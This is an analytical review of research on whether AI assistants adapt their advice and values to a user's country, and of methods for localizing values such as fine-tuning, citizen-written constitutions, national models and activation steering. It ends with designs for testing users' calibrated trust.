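Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, coded both stance and framing in advice from Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. Pourdavood took 55 World Values Survey questions on which countries differ widely, about subjects such as religion, gender, tolerance and political authority, and rewrote each as a request for advice. For example, the question on whether homosexuality is justifiable became a message from a parent whose 19-year-old son has come out and whose grandparents want him to hear that it is wrong.

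Claude answered each of the 55 requests 13 times, once without a country and once for each of 12 countries, with the country named in a first sentence such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt". A second copy of Claude Sonnet 4 then placed the advice in each of the 715 answers on the original WVS scale. It also sorted each answer into one of five strategies, from "directive", which gives clear advice, to "deferral", which leaves the matter to the user's own values or culture.

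Naming the country hardly changed the coded stance. Pourdavood reports each country's average shift as Cohen's d, which divides a difference by the spread of the scores. A value of 0.2 is conventionally considered small. The shifts ranged from −0.174 for Bangladesh to 0.089 for France, with an average size of 0.108, and none was statistically significant.

Averages like these can hide changes, because shifts on different questions may cancel out. For example, a more conservative answer is a lower number on the homosexuality question but a higher one on whether homosexual couples make good parents. Counting how many answers moved, and in which direction, avoids this problem. For 11 of the 12 countries, Pourdavood could compare 545 question-country pairs with survey results. In 75% of them, the code was the same with and without the country. Of the 138 that moved, 83 (60%) moved towards the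 country's average and 55 moved away.

Even the 60% may overstate Claude's sensitivity to the country. Claude gave one answer to each prompt, with the randomness setting at its maximum, so some of the 138 changes are probably due to chance. One unusual answer to a prompt that named no country would also create false shifts for several countries at once. If the advice starts near one end of a scale, as Claude's survey answers usually did, a random change will tend to move it towards the middle, where most countries are.

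Pourdavood also gave Claude the 55 questions as a direct survey, asking each one five times. Claude's answers correlated best with Germany's (0.86) and worst with Libya's (0.28), and the United States ranked 14th. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough valid answers, Claude's answer was outside the range of the 90 country averages. On homosexuality, for example, it chose 10 out of 10, while the country averages ranged from 1.12 to 9.02.

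That comparison is less dramatic than it sounds. A country can average 10 only if every respondent answers 10, so any person who answers 10, as many Danes presumably do, is also outside the range of country averages. Claude's answers resemble those of one very consistent liberal more than those of a population. It gave the same answer all five times on 40 of the 47 questions.

### How far the Claude result can be trusted

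Pourdavood's cue was a single sentence about where the user is writing from. Wedgwood and colleagues found that such a cue changes models' survey answers less than a persona does, so Pourdavood's results don't show what would happen if a company wrote "you advise people in Egypt, most of whom put family first" into the system prompt.

Using Claude to code Claude's answers is also risky, because a judge with the same outlook might treat a liberal recommendation as neutral. A human rater who coded 40 of the answers agreed closely with Claude (weighted kappa of 0.93 for stance, kappa of 0.96 for strategy). But as Pourdavood notes, the human and the model share a Western perspective, so both could make the same mistakes.

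Separate evidence indicates that language models are unreliable judges of one another. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models' descriptions of their own behaviour with ratings by 151 people and by several model judges. On one trait, responsiveness, the self-descriptions correlated 0.53 with the model judges' ratings and 0.18 with the people's ratings. Agreement between models is therefore not enough to show that a person would agree with them.

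A flaw in Pourdavood's procedure partly blinded the judge to the country. The judge never received the user's message, so it saw the country's name only if Claude repeated it in its answer. The judge also had to infer the dilemma from the advice, which makes its close agreement with the human rater more impressive.

Anthropic has since replaced Claude Sonnet 4 several times. The smaller, newer Claude Haiku 4.5 gave nearly the same answers to the survey (a correlation of 0.96), but Pourdavood does not report any advice from it.

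According to the paper's summary, Claude adjusts its framing to the user's country but not its position. The results show less adjustment of framing than this suggests. Across all answers, 61% presented several views and leaned towards one, 30% were directive, 5% were evenly balanced and 3.5% deferred to the user. This mix depended strongly on the subject. Claude was directive in 80% of its answers on gender and family but only 13% on moral questions such as abortion. The mix barely depended on the country, and Claude was not noticeably more deferential to users in Egypt or Nigeria than to users in Sweden.

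By these measures, naming a country mostly made no difference. Claude may have become more formal or mentioned relatives more often, but the five strategies wouldn't capture that. They also measure more than framing, because an answer that defers to the user or balances both sides has no clear stance.

### Three models under four conditions

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports much more movement. The audit put ten dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for ten countries. In one, a newly married woman's husband expects her to give up her career. In another, similar to the case of the woman with the hospital job, an eldest child with struggling parents gets an offer abroad.

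The audit varies the language and the country separately, which gives four conditions. Two other language models scored every answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and the table gives the average of their scores for all three assistants.

| | No country named | "I am from ..." |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.23 | 3.71 |
| Local language | 3.94 | 3.74 |

The bottom row shows the effect of naming the country with the language held constant, and the right-hand column shows the effect of the language with the country held constant. The top-left cell is less reliable. It contains only ten answers from each assistant, since an English prompt without a country is the same for everyone, and the judges scored those answers as advice to an American.

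The judges' instructions always named the user's country, even when the assistant didn't have that information. Naming Nigeria, for example, might lead a judge to rate the same words as more collectivist.

Nigeria provides a check on this. The audit used English as Nigeria's local language, so the Nigerian prompt that didn't name a country was identical to the American one. The answers averaged 4.17 when the judges thought the user was Nigerian and 4.23 when they thought the user was American, which suggests that the judges' beliefs about the user's country made little difference. When the assistants were told that the user was from Nigeria, the average fell to 3.78. This drop of about 0.4 on a five-point scale is modest, but Pourdavood's results gave no reason to expect it.

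Adding the sentence in the local language lowered the average by about half a point in Spanish for Mexico and in Chinese, hardly changed it in Russian or German, and raised it by 0.17 in Portuguese for Brazil.

The effect of language also varied by model. When prompts in both languages named the country, Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, and Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. Jeripity Venkata calls GPT-5.4 indifferent to language because its difference was not statistically significant. But its advice was also more individualist in the local language, by 0.09 points, so there is little evidence that it behaves differently from Gemini. Google Translate produced the local-language prompts, and translation alone could easily cause shifts this small.

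The audit's best-known result, that the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the values of people in the same countries, is not usable. The audit reports the largest gap in Nigeria and the reverse pattern only in Japan. It matches the dilemmas about arranged and unhappy marriages to WVS question Q45, which it describes as a question about divorce, although Q45 asks whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. It matches three other dilemmas to Q71, which asks about confidence in the government. It also gives Japan 5.00 out of 5 on Q45 and attributes this to the end of the answer scale, which would mean that everyone surveyed in Japan gave the same answer. These problems don't affect the comparisons between the four conditions, which don't use the survey.

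### Why the two studies may disagree

The disagreement between the two studies is smaller for Claude than it looks. In the audit, Claude's English advice was more collectivist in the version that named a country than in the version that didn't (d = −0.55), but the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.35 to 0.13, which includes zero. The intervals for Gemini (−1.86 to −0.72) and GPT-5.4 (−1.28 to −0.06) exclude zero. All three comparisons rely on the weak American baseline. Still, both studies are compatible with Claude reacting little to the user's country, and the other two assistants may react more.

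The difference in what the judges scored probably matters even more. Pourdavood's judge had to infer which answer to a particular question the advice implied. Jeripity Venkata's judges rated how individualist the whole reply was, which mixes stance and framing. Suppose an assistant tells the woman to take the hospital job. Once it knows her country, it still advises her to take the job, but first praises her concern for her father and suggests talking with him. Pourdavood's method should give the two replies the same code, but Jeripity Venkata's judges could well rate the second as more collectivist. Similarly, Claude can respond more warmly to a flawed business plan in Hindi and still give the same verdict.

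The dilemmas differ too. Pourdavood chose the subjects that divide countries most, including homosexuality and military rule, and developers may have trained Claude to hold firm on many of them. The audit's dilemmas concern family and work, where a compromise is often sensible. The cues also differ slightly, since "I am from Nigeria" implies more about a person's background than "I'm writing to you from Nigeria".

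Both researchers have published the assistants' answers, so blind raters could settle part of this question with little extra work by coding the audit's 840 answers for the recommended action alone. If the difference between the conditions disappears, the audit measured framing. If it remains, naming a country changes what some assistants advise, though this wouldn't show whether it should.

### Personas and native-language advice

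A company that can't write Korean prompts might instead test its assistant in English with a Korean persona. Won and Hu compared this method with asking for advice in the target language. They took 600 questions about family, friends, relationships and work from an English-language forum and machine-translated them into 12 languages. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered the translated questions in those languages and the English originals as "a native Korean speaker", "a native Dutch speaker" and so on.

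The persona used more positive and friendly words, but its advice was less concrete and showed less attention to the other person's feelings. It also gave less practical help, such as what to say first or how to respond to an objection. The persona would seem the more caring adviser if judged only by its vocabulary.

The results of the multiple-choice question about the best action were as follows, averaged over the models and languages.

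| Action chosen | English, no persona | English, native-speaker persona | Local language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontation | 34.1% | 32.3% | 28.8% |
| Redirection | 52.0% | 53.4% | 57.6% |
| Disengagement | 13.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% |

Won and Hu's persona changed the choices by less than two percentage points, while the language changed them by more than five. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that naming a country brought models' survey answers closer to those of its people than using its language did. These findings don't conflict, because Rigouts Terryn and Bulté named a nationality in their prompts and measured closeness to real people's answers, whereas Won and Hu's "native Korean speaker" persona names only a language. Won and Hu have no human answers for comparison, so their results don't show whether Koreans would choose redirection more often.

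A weakness of their style measurements is that the models translated their own local-language answers into English before anyone scored them, which could have changed the tone. Poorly translated questions are less likely to explain the differences, because nearly all the differences kept the same direction when the researchers used only the best translations.

An earlier experiment shows how a persona can add national colour without changing the advice. In *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) asked five models to give advice as natives of 36 countries, and also asked for advice in 36 languages. One question was whether children fighting over toys should compete or negotiate. When Llama 3 was told to be "proudly and thoroughly" from Italy, it began with "Amico mio!", praised the harmony of Italian families and recommended negotiation.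 It also recommended talking things over when asked in Italian without the persona.

Across all the prompts, the models gave somewhat more individualist advice when they played people from countries that score as individualist in Hofstede's data, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.46. The correlations on his other dimensions were mostly weaker, and several were negative. The models could usually sort countries by these values when the researchers tested them, so ignorance doesn't fully explain the poor match between their advice and Hofstede's data.

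### Do stated values predict choices?

The values an assistant states may also differ from those reflected in its choices. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) tested this in *Mind the Value-Action Gap* using 132 settings, each pairing one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics, such as work in India or religion in the United States. For each of 56 values, they first asked each model whether it agreed with the value in that setting, then asked it to choose between an action that fitted the value and one that went against it.

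The seven models contradicted themselves in 14% to 19% of cases. The paper's main measure, an F1 score for the values that a model rejects, makes the problem look worse. GPT-4o-mini, the best model, scored 0.67 for the United States and 0.47 for the Philippines. Models reject only 20% to 30% of the values, so a few contradictions lower this score a lot. Several models did worse for African and Asian countries than for Western ones, so an assistant that does well when tested in English for Americans may do worse when sold in Manila.

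Some of the contradictions may come from the actions, which a language model wrote. In one case, a model rejected "social power" at work in India and then chose to delegate tasks and hold a team to its deadlines. Shen and colleagues count that as a contradiction, but many managers would consider delegating and enforcing deadlines part of their job.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used 3,000 real dilemmas from Reddit to compare the values that ten American and Chinese models reported on a questionnaire with the values behind their choices. The correlation was only 0.32. The 47 Americans who did the same tasks also showed a gap, with a correlation of 0.41.

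The ten models made almost the same choices, with correlations of 0.99 or more between every pair, whichever country they came from. The average choices of the 47 Americans also had a correlation of 0.99 with the models', even though the individuals differed greatly. The options may have made some values look more sensible than others in most of the dilemmas, in which case almost any reasonable adviser would show the same pattern. The correlations may therefore not be strong evidence that a Chinese model gives the same advice as an American one.

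Other recent work also mostly finds that self-reports are weak evidence of how a model behaves. Contreras found an average correlation of only 0.09 between models' descriptions of themselves and people's ratings of their behaviour. Only verbosity had a much higher correlation (0.40). *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports that 25 models' self-ratings predicted their behaviour poorly, even when the researchers built each scenario from the statement the model had rated.

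*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) is more favourable to questionnaires. It found that when models answered a detailed questionnaire and had their behaviour tested in the same session, their self-reports predicted their behaviour about as well as people's intentions predict theirs. When the behaviour was tested in a separate session, self-reports no longer predicted sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but still predicted some other traits. A tester who asks about values and then requests advice in the same chat may therefore find a consistency that users won't see, because they don't begin with a questionnaire.

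Assistants increasingly act as well as give advice. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as agents, which carry out tasks step by step with software tools. Each of the 4,335 tasks contains a conflict between two values that the instructions don't mention, and a language model judges which value the agent's steps favoured. When the researchers gave four models the same conflicts as multiple-choice questions, the models' priorities were quite different from those they showed as agents.

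GPT-5.4 shows how much the task can matter. Jeripity Venkata's judges rated its advice as clearly individualist. In another study, where it acted as an agent, it ranked family loyalty second among 14 everyday values and independence tenth. The studies used different situations and scales, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. But a company that had seen only one study would misdescribe the model's attitude to families.

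The program that connects a model to its tools also affected how the model ranked values. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked conformity seventh in a basic set-up and second in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program. Dong and colleagues didn't vary the user's country, so their results can't show whether localization carries over from advice to action. A company can test that by having its localized assistant write to the hospital on the woman's behalf, in the same program that people in her country will use, and checking whether the assistant accepts the job, declines it or asks for more time.

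## Changing the values themselves

A system prompt covers only the cases its writers thought of, and it stops affecting the model once it is removed. A developer who wants a deeper change can train the model further on local answers, train it on principles that local people helped to write, build a national model, or alter the model's internal calculations while it produces an answer.

Any of these methods might bring a model's survey answers closer to a country's. But a model trained on survey answers may have learned only how to fill in the survey. To show that the model's values have adapted, a developer has to test it on topics and tasks left out of the training, using prompts that don't name the country. Few studies of these methods include such tests.

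### Training on a country's answers

Fine-tuning changes θ by training a finished model a little further on a small, chosen set of examples. Most studies use a version called LoRA, which takes less computation because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra numbers to add to them. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the new table is W + BA, where B and A are long, thin tables. When W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a typical LoRA trains about half a million numbers instead of 17 million. Developers call the extra numbers an adapter, and a company can keep one for each country.

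An early experiment shows why such training needs a control. In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) took mT5, a small multilingual model that fills gaps in text, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles, news reports, the Bible or the Quran. Before and after, they had it complete 237 sentences based on WVS questions, in 13 languages. Training on only 2,000 sentences changed 7% to 35% of its answers when the text was Wikipedia or news, and 9% to 43% when it was scripture. The direction of the change depended mostly on the language of the test, not on the training text. So if a developer trains a model on Korean survey answers and a fifth of its own answers change, that alone is not evidence that the model has learned Korean values. The developer needs to compare it with a copy trained for just as long on other text.

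In the same year, Li and colleagues introduced CultureLLM, which takes a country's answers to WVS questions, generates reworded versions as extra examples, and trains an adapter for each culture. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, tested whether such adapters learn anything specific to their cultures. If they do, the Korean adapter, for example, should score best on Korean texts. They trained ten adapters, including Korean, Turkish and Arab ones, and used each to identify offensive texts in all ten cultures' test sets. For each culture, they divided the score of its own adapter by the score of the best adapter, so an average of 1 would mean that no adapter was beaten on its own culture's texts. The average was 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.81 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.92 for Qwen2.5 7B.

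The training improved the judgments of a version of Llama that had never been made into an assistant, but this was partly because it gave fewer unusable replies (15%, down from 20%). The assistant version got slightly worse at the task and lost nearly three points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

Adding descriptions of social norms in everyday situations made the adapters more distinct, with averages of 0.89, 0.83 and 0.94. The descriptions may have helped because a survey answer shows that family is "very important" but not what anyone should do about it. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) also based its training data on social norms, but used survey questions and personas to test the result.

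Survey training can preserve disagreement if the developer plans for it. For *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained eight national models on about 150,000 examples, matching the mix of answers to each country's population. If 70% of a country agreed with a statement, 70% of the examples did too. The trained models were close to their countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map and on Hofstede's dimensions. But the map uses WVS questions, and the models had trained on the WVS, so a close match on the map doesn't show whether their values changed more broadly.

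In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) tested models on questions that were left out of their training. The models were trained on 100,000 answers that people in 12 countries gave to 15 World Values Survey questions, and then predicted people's answers to six other questions. Each prompt described a respondent in about 60 words, including country and general outlook. Training improved the best model, a version of Llama called Tulu 3 70B, from 49.7% correct to 57.9%. Always giving each question's most common answer would have scored 52.6%, so the trained model beat that baseline by only 5.3 percentage points.

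The model's answers also became more uniform. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of people's answers, so a ratio of 1 would mean that the model reproduced the full spread of opinion. The ratio fell from 0.64 to 0.50. After training, it was 0.11 for Nigeria, compared with 0.70 to 0.87 for rich Western countries, so the model attributed almost the same answer to all Nigerians on any one question. Raising the temperature didn't restore the variety. An assistant trained this way might tell the woman with the hospital offer to stay every time, although 30% of her compatriots would tell her to go. Every prompt named the country, so Ziaei measured the model's predictions of people's answers rather than its default position.

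Training can also move an error from one group to another. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, asked Bielik, a Polish model, how important God is in the lives of 63 kinds of people, such as American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. They then trained it on the answers that the five worst-matched groups, all American, had given to other World Values Survey questions. The training used fewer than 1,200 examples, took under 15 minutes on one chip, and reduced the error by 16.8%. Afterwards, the five worst-matched groups were all elderly Chinese people. That shift may not matter to a company that serves only one country. However, the error was measured on a single question about God, which is a narrow basis for saying that a model has improved.

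Developers can also train a model on local people's choices between pairs of answers, for instance with direct preference optimization (DPO). This method is limited because people can choose only between the answers they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compared 21 models with people in five countries. People's preferences varied widely within each country, while the models' answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values in every language, though some models switched in Hindi. If both answers in a pair tell the woman to take the job, the model can't learn from Koreans' choices that she should stay, however many people take part.

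The content of training examples seems to matter more than their language. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite work by Jinnai in which a model trained on English data that reflected Japanese moral norms outperformed one trained on Japanese data that reflected Western norms.

### Writing the principles with the population

Developers can state the values in a constitution that people can read and dispute, rather than leave them implicit in thousands of survey answers or preferences. The model first revises its own answers to follow the constitution, and developers train it on the revised versions. A model then judges answers by the same principles, and developers use its judgments instead of human ratings for further training. Like fine-tuning, this changes the weights. Anthropic's constitution may be one reason Claude's advice hardly changed when Pourdavood named a country.

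Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose in *Living constitutions* that a country with its own model should write the model's constitution with its citizens, and use Denmark as their example. They argue that the model will otherwise have, at best, the norms that the leading developers chose. They want the constitution to have separate sections that people revise regularly, a source for every statement, and a record of who wrote it and for whom. They also want everyone affected to have a say through their representatives.

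Their most useful idea is a way to record disagreement. Suppose a committee of citizens and developers debates what a grown child owes a lonely parent. If its members agree, the committee marks the provision *settled*. If informed people still disagree, and the disagreement divides social groups and not just individuals, the committee marks it *contested*, and the constitution contains a main version and a minority version of equal standing. The committee can also mark a matter *underdetermined* and leave it open, for instance where two countries' laws conflict.

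When a provision is contested, the assistant could describe both views to the woman, follow the main version by default, or decline and refer her to a person. Beltoft and colleagues leave that choice to the people who train and deploy the model.

They simulated the process with 1,000 citizens, who propose and contest provisions, and a committee of 50, which decides, but they have not trained a model on such a constitution. When developers held half the committee seats, the process withstood attempts to insert harmful provisions with up to 55% of citizens malicious. When developers held a quarter of the seats and at least three quarters of citizens were malicious, it typically failed completely. The protection comes from the developers, who are assumed to be honest in the simulation, so making the process safer leaves citizens with less power.

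The simulation also labels every provision as harmful or harmless. The labels are hidden, but honest committee members usually identify them correctly. A daughter's duty to her father has no such label, so the results are a poor guide to how a real committee would handle a conflict of values.

In an earlier experiment, Saffron Huang and colleagues trained a model on principles gathered from the public. Czolgowski and Iyasele report that this reduced the model's bias on nine social dimensions, while its MMLU score stayed within 0.1% of the original. But the bias test measures stereotypes about social groups, not whether the model's advice moved closer to what the public would recommend.

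### Building a national model

Developers can train a national model from nothing, but many start with a foreign model and train it further on text in local languages.

Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Foreign*, compared six models made for India with six global ones. They used 94 GlobalOpinionQA questions on which Indians and Americans clearly differ, and measured which country each model leaned towards:

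lean = [Sim(model, India) − Sim(model, US)] / [1 − Sim(India, US)].

Sim is the similarity between two sets of answers, from 0 to 1. A lean of 1 is fully Indian, −1 is fully American and 0 is neutral. GPT-4o has no lean score because it doesn't expose the probabilities needed to compute one.

No model leaned significantly towards India. Sarvam-M, the best-performing Indian model, leaned 22% of the way towards the United States, further than Mistral 3.1, the French model its makers built it from. On one question, whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country, 30% of Indians chose "very good" and 17% "very bad", while 63% of Americans chose "very bad". Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98%. Asking in Hindi or telling the models to answer as an average Indian made little difference.

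The extra training didn't reliably add knowledge of India either. On questions about Indian customs, Sarvam-M got 79% right and Mistral 81%. Gajendra, an Indian model built on Llama 2, got 45% right, compared with 57% for Llama 2 itself. Agarwal and colleagues also had 115 Indians write short texts on subjects such as their favourite festival. Of these, 91 got suggestions from either GPT-4o or Sarvam-M. Both models' suggestions made the writing more Western or more exotic.

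At least four of the six Indian models were foreign models with further training, so the study mostly tests that method rather than a country training its own model from scratch. Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of text rooted in Indian life, especially for the first stage of training.

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) likewise found that American values persist in Chinese models. Czolgowski and Iyasele also tested an American, a Polish and a Chinese model, and none of them matched its home country best. The worst match was between the Chinese model and the Chinese population, but that model was also by far the smallest. The study also used Slovaks in place of Poles, whom the latest WVS did not cover. The fact that Kanana and EXAONE were made in Korea isn't evidence that they hold Korean values, though these results don't show that they hold American ones either.

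### Steering the model from inside

Steering changes a model's activations and leaves its weights and prompt unchanged. Activations are the long lists of numbers that the model's layers use to represent the text so far. A developer with access to them can calculate how they differ between two kinds of prompt and add that difference whenever the model answers.

In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2026) used steering on a problem they call the explicit–implicit localization gap. When they asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered orange, as an American would. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green. The model had the local knowledge but didn't use it until the prompt mentioned Japan.

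To measure the gap, they gave seven models questions with two possible answers, one American and one local, such as which of two names a person is likelier to have. They asked in English with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" (explicit), and in Turkish with no country named (implicit):

gap = share of local answers (explicit) − share of local answers (implicit).

Besides Turkish, they used Russian, French and Bengali. The gap was usually more than 10 percentage points, and it reached 68 points in Bengali for Aya 8B, a model designed to be multilingual. The gap averaged 35 points for Gemma 2 9B and 22 for the larger Gemma 2 27B. GPT-4o's result is harder to interpret because it declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities when no country was stated.

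The researchers had models write 30 stories for each of 24 prompts. When the prompt named the country, the stories resembled one another more, and a language model rated them as more stereotyped.

Veselovsky and colleagues then tried to get the local answers by steering. They took prompts that stated the country and drew a local answer from the model (D⁺), and the same prompts without the country, which drew the other answer (D⁻). The steering vector for layer j is the average activation in the first set minus the average in the second:

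v⁽ʲ⁾ = (1/|D⁺|) Σ h⁽ʲ⁾(x) over x in D⁺ − (1/|D⁻|) Σ h⁽ʲ⁾(x) over x in D⁻.

Here, h⁽ʲ⁾(x) is the activation at the last fragment of prompt x. Everything the two sets have in common cancels out, which leaves roughly the effect of having read "I live in Turkey". While the model writes its answer, the researchers add the vector with strength α:

new h⁽ʲ⁾ = h⁽ʲ⁾ + αv⁽ʲ⁾.

They did this with Gemma 2 9B. The table shows how often it chose the local answer, when guessing would give 50%.

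| Task | No country named | Steered, vector from all tasks | Steered, vector from names only | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 55% | 73% | 77% | 91% |
| Cities | 47% | 87% | 90% | 100% |
| Customs and other cultural facts | 74% | 79% | 80% | 88% |
| Cultural questions written by another model | 48% | 61% | 62% | 84% |

Steering recovered much, but not all, of the effect of naming the country. A vector made only from questions about names worked just as well on cities and customs, so it must capture something more general than names. Even a vector averaged over the other cultures helped, raising the share of local answers for Turkey from 56% to 68%. The steered stories were nearly as varied as those written with no country named, and the judge found them less stereotyped than those with the country named. But steering lowered the model's MMLU score by 2 to 4 points and its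 score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by 8 to 11 points.

These tasks mostly concern names, cities and customs, which are matters of fact. They show that steering helps a model draw on what it has learned about Turkey, but not that steering changes the model's values. A steered assistant might assume that the woman is called Ayşe and lives in Izmir, and still tell her to take the job.

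The vector also comes from prompts that state a country, so it may reproduce inside the model the imitation those prompts cause. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) distinguishes the values a model expresses by itself from those it expresses because a prompt asks for them.

In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) steered values directly, without using country names. They wrote 600 dilemmas about family, work and law, based on the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. In one, a company considers replacing religious holidays with days off that employees choose. They made a steering vector by subtracting the activations for the traditional choice from those for the secular one. They used half the dilemmas to make the vector and tested three small models on the other half.

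The steered models' choices moved in the intended direction, up to a limit beyond which more steering had no further effect. But moving a model along one axis of the map also moved it along the other. Dang and colleagues measured this as

E = |movement on the other axis| / |movement on the intended axis|,

and found values from 0.72 to 0.81. If a company steers its assistant 10 points towards tradition, it should therefore expect a shift of seven or eight points on the axis that includes trust in strangers and acceptance of homosexuality. The two axes are also correlated among real countries (0.47), so the models may have learned a pattern that exists in the world. That is no comfort to a company that wanted to change only the advice about parents.

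Combining steering with a prompt that described the target country brought the models closest to that country's survey results, but it meant naming the country again. It also reduced the models' general knowledge the most, with Gemma's score on a multilingual version of MMLU falling from 61% to 53%.

Too much steering can itself do harm. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) steered Qwen3-8B towards a list of twelve Chinese social values and improved its accuracy on five of the seven overlapping dimensions of another test. But in an experiment that varied the steering strength, α, the model's scores dropped sharply once α exceeded 1.

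### The transfer test

To find out whether any of these methods has changed its assistant's values, a company can train the assistant on one kind of item and test it on others. For example, it might train a model on Koreans' survey answers about work, religion and neighbours, leaving out everything about parents and grown children. It would then test the model with survey questions about parents, requests for advice such as the woman's, and tasks that require a choice, such as answering the hospital's letter.

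None of the test prompts should name Korea or hint at it. Veselovsky and colleagues found that a single word for a local dish, coin, city or object closed much of the explicit–implicit gap, so mentioning a salary in won could be enough to make the model role-play a Korean. The prompts can be in Korean, as long as the company compares the results with the original model's answers in Korean.

The company also needs two more copies of the model as controls. It trains one on the same questions with the original model's own answers, to measure how much training alone changes the model. It trains the other on answers from another country, such as Denmark. If the Danish copy moves towards Korean opinion as much as the Korean copy does, the shift is not specific to Korea.

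Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test to this one in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, though they studied ten basic values, such as security and achievement, and not countries. They had three open models rate how much each of 594 statements, such as one about setting high standards for oneself, motivated them. Then they fine-tuned a copy of each model to give the lowest rating, 1 out of 6, to every statement about one value, and to rate the rest as before. They also trained a control copy on the same statements with all its ratings unchanged.

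On statements that the models hadn't seen, ratings for the chosen value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average, and ratings for the other values changed by 0.2 to 0.6. Nie and colleagues then gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one, the writer has just got out of debt and refuses a friend a large loan. Someone who cares a great deal about security would side with the writer, so a model trained to care less about it should side with the friend more often. The measure was

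gain = Σ wₖ × (pₖ after training − pₖ in the control),

where pₖ is the probability of verdict k. The weight w is 1 for the verdict expected of someone who cares little about the value, −1 for the opposite verdict and 0.5 for the remaining one.

The average gain was 5% for Falcon3 7B, 11% for Llama 3.1 8B and 18.5% for Qwen3 8B. A gain of 18.5% is equivalent to moving about nine percentage points of probability from one verdict to its opposite. The change is modest, but training only on ratings shifted the models' judgments about real quarrels. Nie and colleagues also tried DPO and steering with the same statements, and found almost no effect or a slightly negative one. In text games that reward points, models trained to care less about achievement also scored lower. Performance on general knowledge and arithmetic did not drop much.

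The results are least encouraging for the values that many localizers would want to change, such as tradition and conformity. An assistant with Western defaults would often need to give these values more weight, but raising a value had much less effect than lowering one, perhaps because the models already rated most values highly. Too few posts concerned tradition to give a reliable result. In all three models, training on conformity changed the ratings but not the verdicts.

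The wording of the training statements may explain that failure. Most of the conformity statements were about following rules and showing restraint. When Nie and colleagues rewrote them to describe things people actively do, the average gain became positive in all three models, but was only 2% to 4%. So a company that wants its assistant to give more weight to parents would probably do better to train it on examples of what grown children do for their parents than on statements that children should obey.

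## Testing whether familiar presentation earns unwarranted trust

A user can't easily tell whether a company has changed its assistant's judgments or only its presentation. Suppose the woman with the hospital offer writes to an assistant called Ji-woo, which addresses her politely and asks after her father. She may well assume that it shares her neighbours' views on parents, and give its advice more weight for that reason. If the company has changed only the presentation, she is mistaken. Finding out whether people make this mistake requires experiments on users, because tests of the model can't show how people respond to it.

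### When more trust is a good thing

Someone who distrusts a sound assistant will ignore good advice or never ask for it, so trust isn't a fault in itself. Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, call trust appropriate when it matches what a system can do.

In *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, Gulati and Oliver (2026) argue that fluent language and a friendly manner lead people to trust chatbots that have done nothing to deserve it. They trace this observation to ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

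*Overreliance* means accepting an assistant's advice when it is wrong. *Calibrated trust* means accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, and researchers can measure it as a difference:

calibrated trust = P(accept | right advice) − P(accept | wrong advice).

In an invented example, a company shows users ten correct and ten incorrect pieces of advice from each of three assistants. A user who judges all the advice correctly scores 100 percentage points, and one who accepts everything scores 0.

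| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | All advice accepted | Calibrated trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 40% | 40 points |
| Localized version A | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 55% | 70 points |
| Localized version B | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 85% | 10 points |

Users accept more advice from both localized versions than from the plain one. Version A helps them because they accept more of the good advice and no more of the bad. With version B, overreliance rises from 20% to 80%. A company that only asked people how much they trusted each assistant would probably pick version B.

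However, calibrated trust doesn't account for how often the assistant is wrong, which for a good assistant is far less than half the time. If 95 of every 100 pieces of advice are right, users of version B accept about 86 good pieces and 4 bad ones, while users of the plain version accept 57 good and 1 bad. Version B might therefore be better for recipes but dangerous for doses of medicine.

### What an experiment has to vary

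To measure calibrated trust, researchers have to vary the advice's presentation and correctness independently, then record which advice people accept. Both presentations need the same content, including the same errors. If the familiar version also gives longer explanations, researchers can't tell whether people responded to the familiarity or the explanations.

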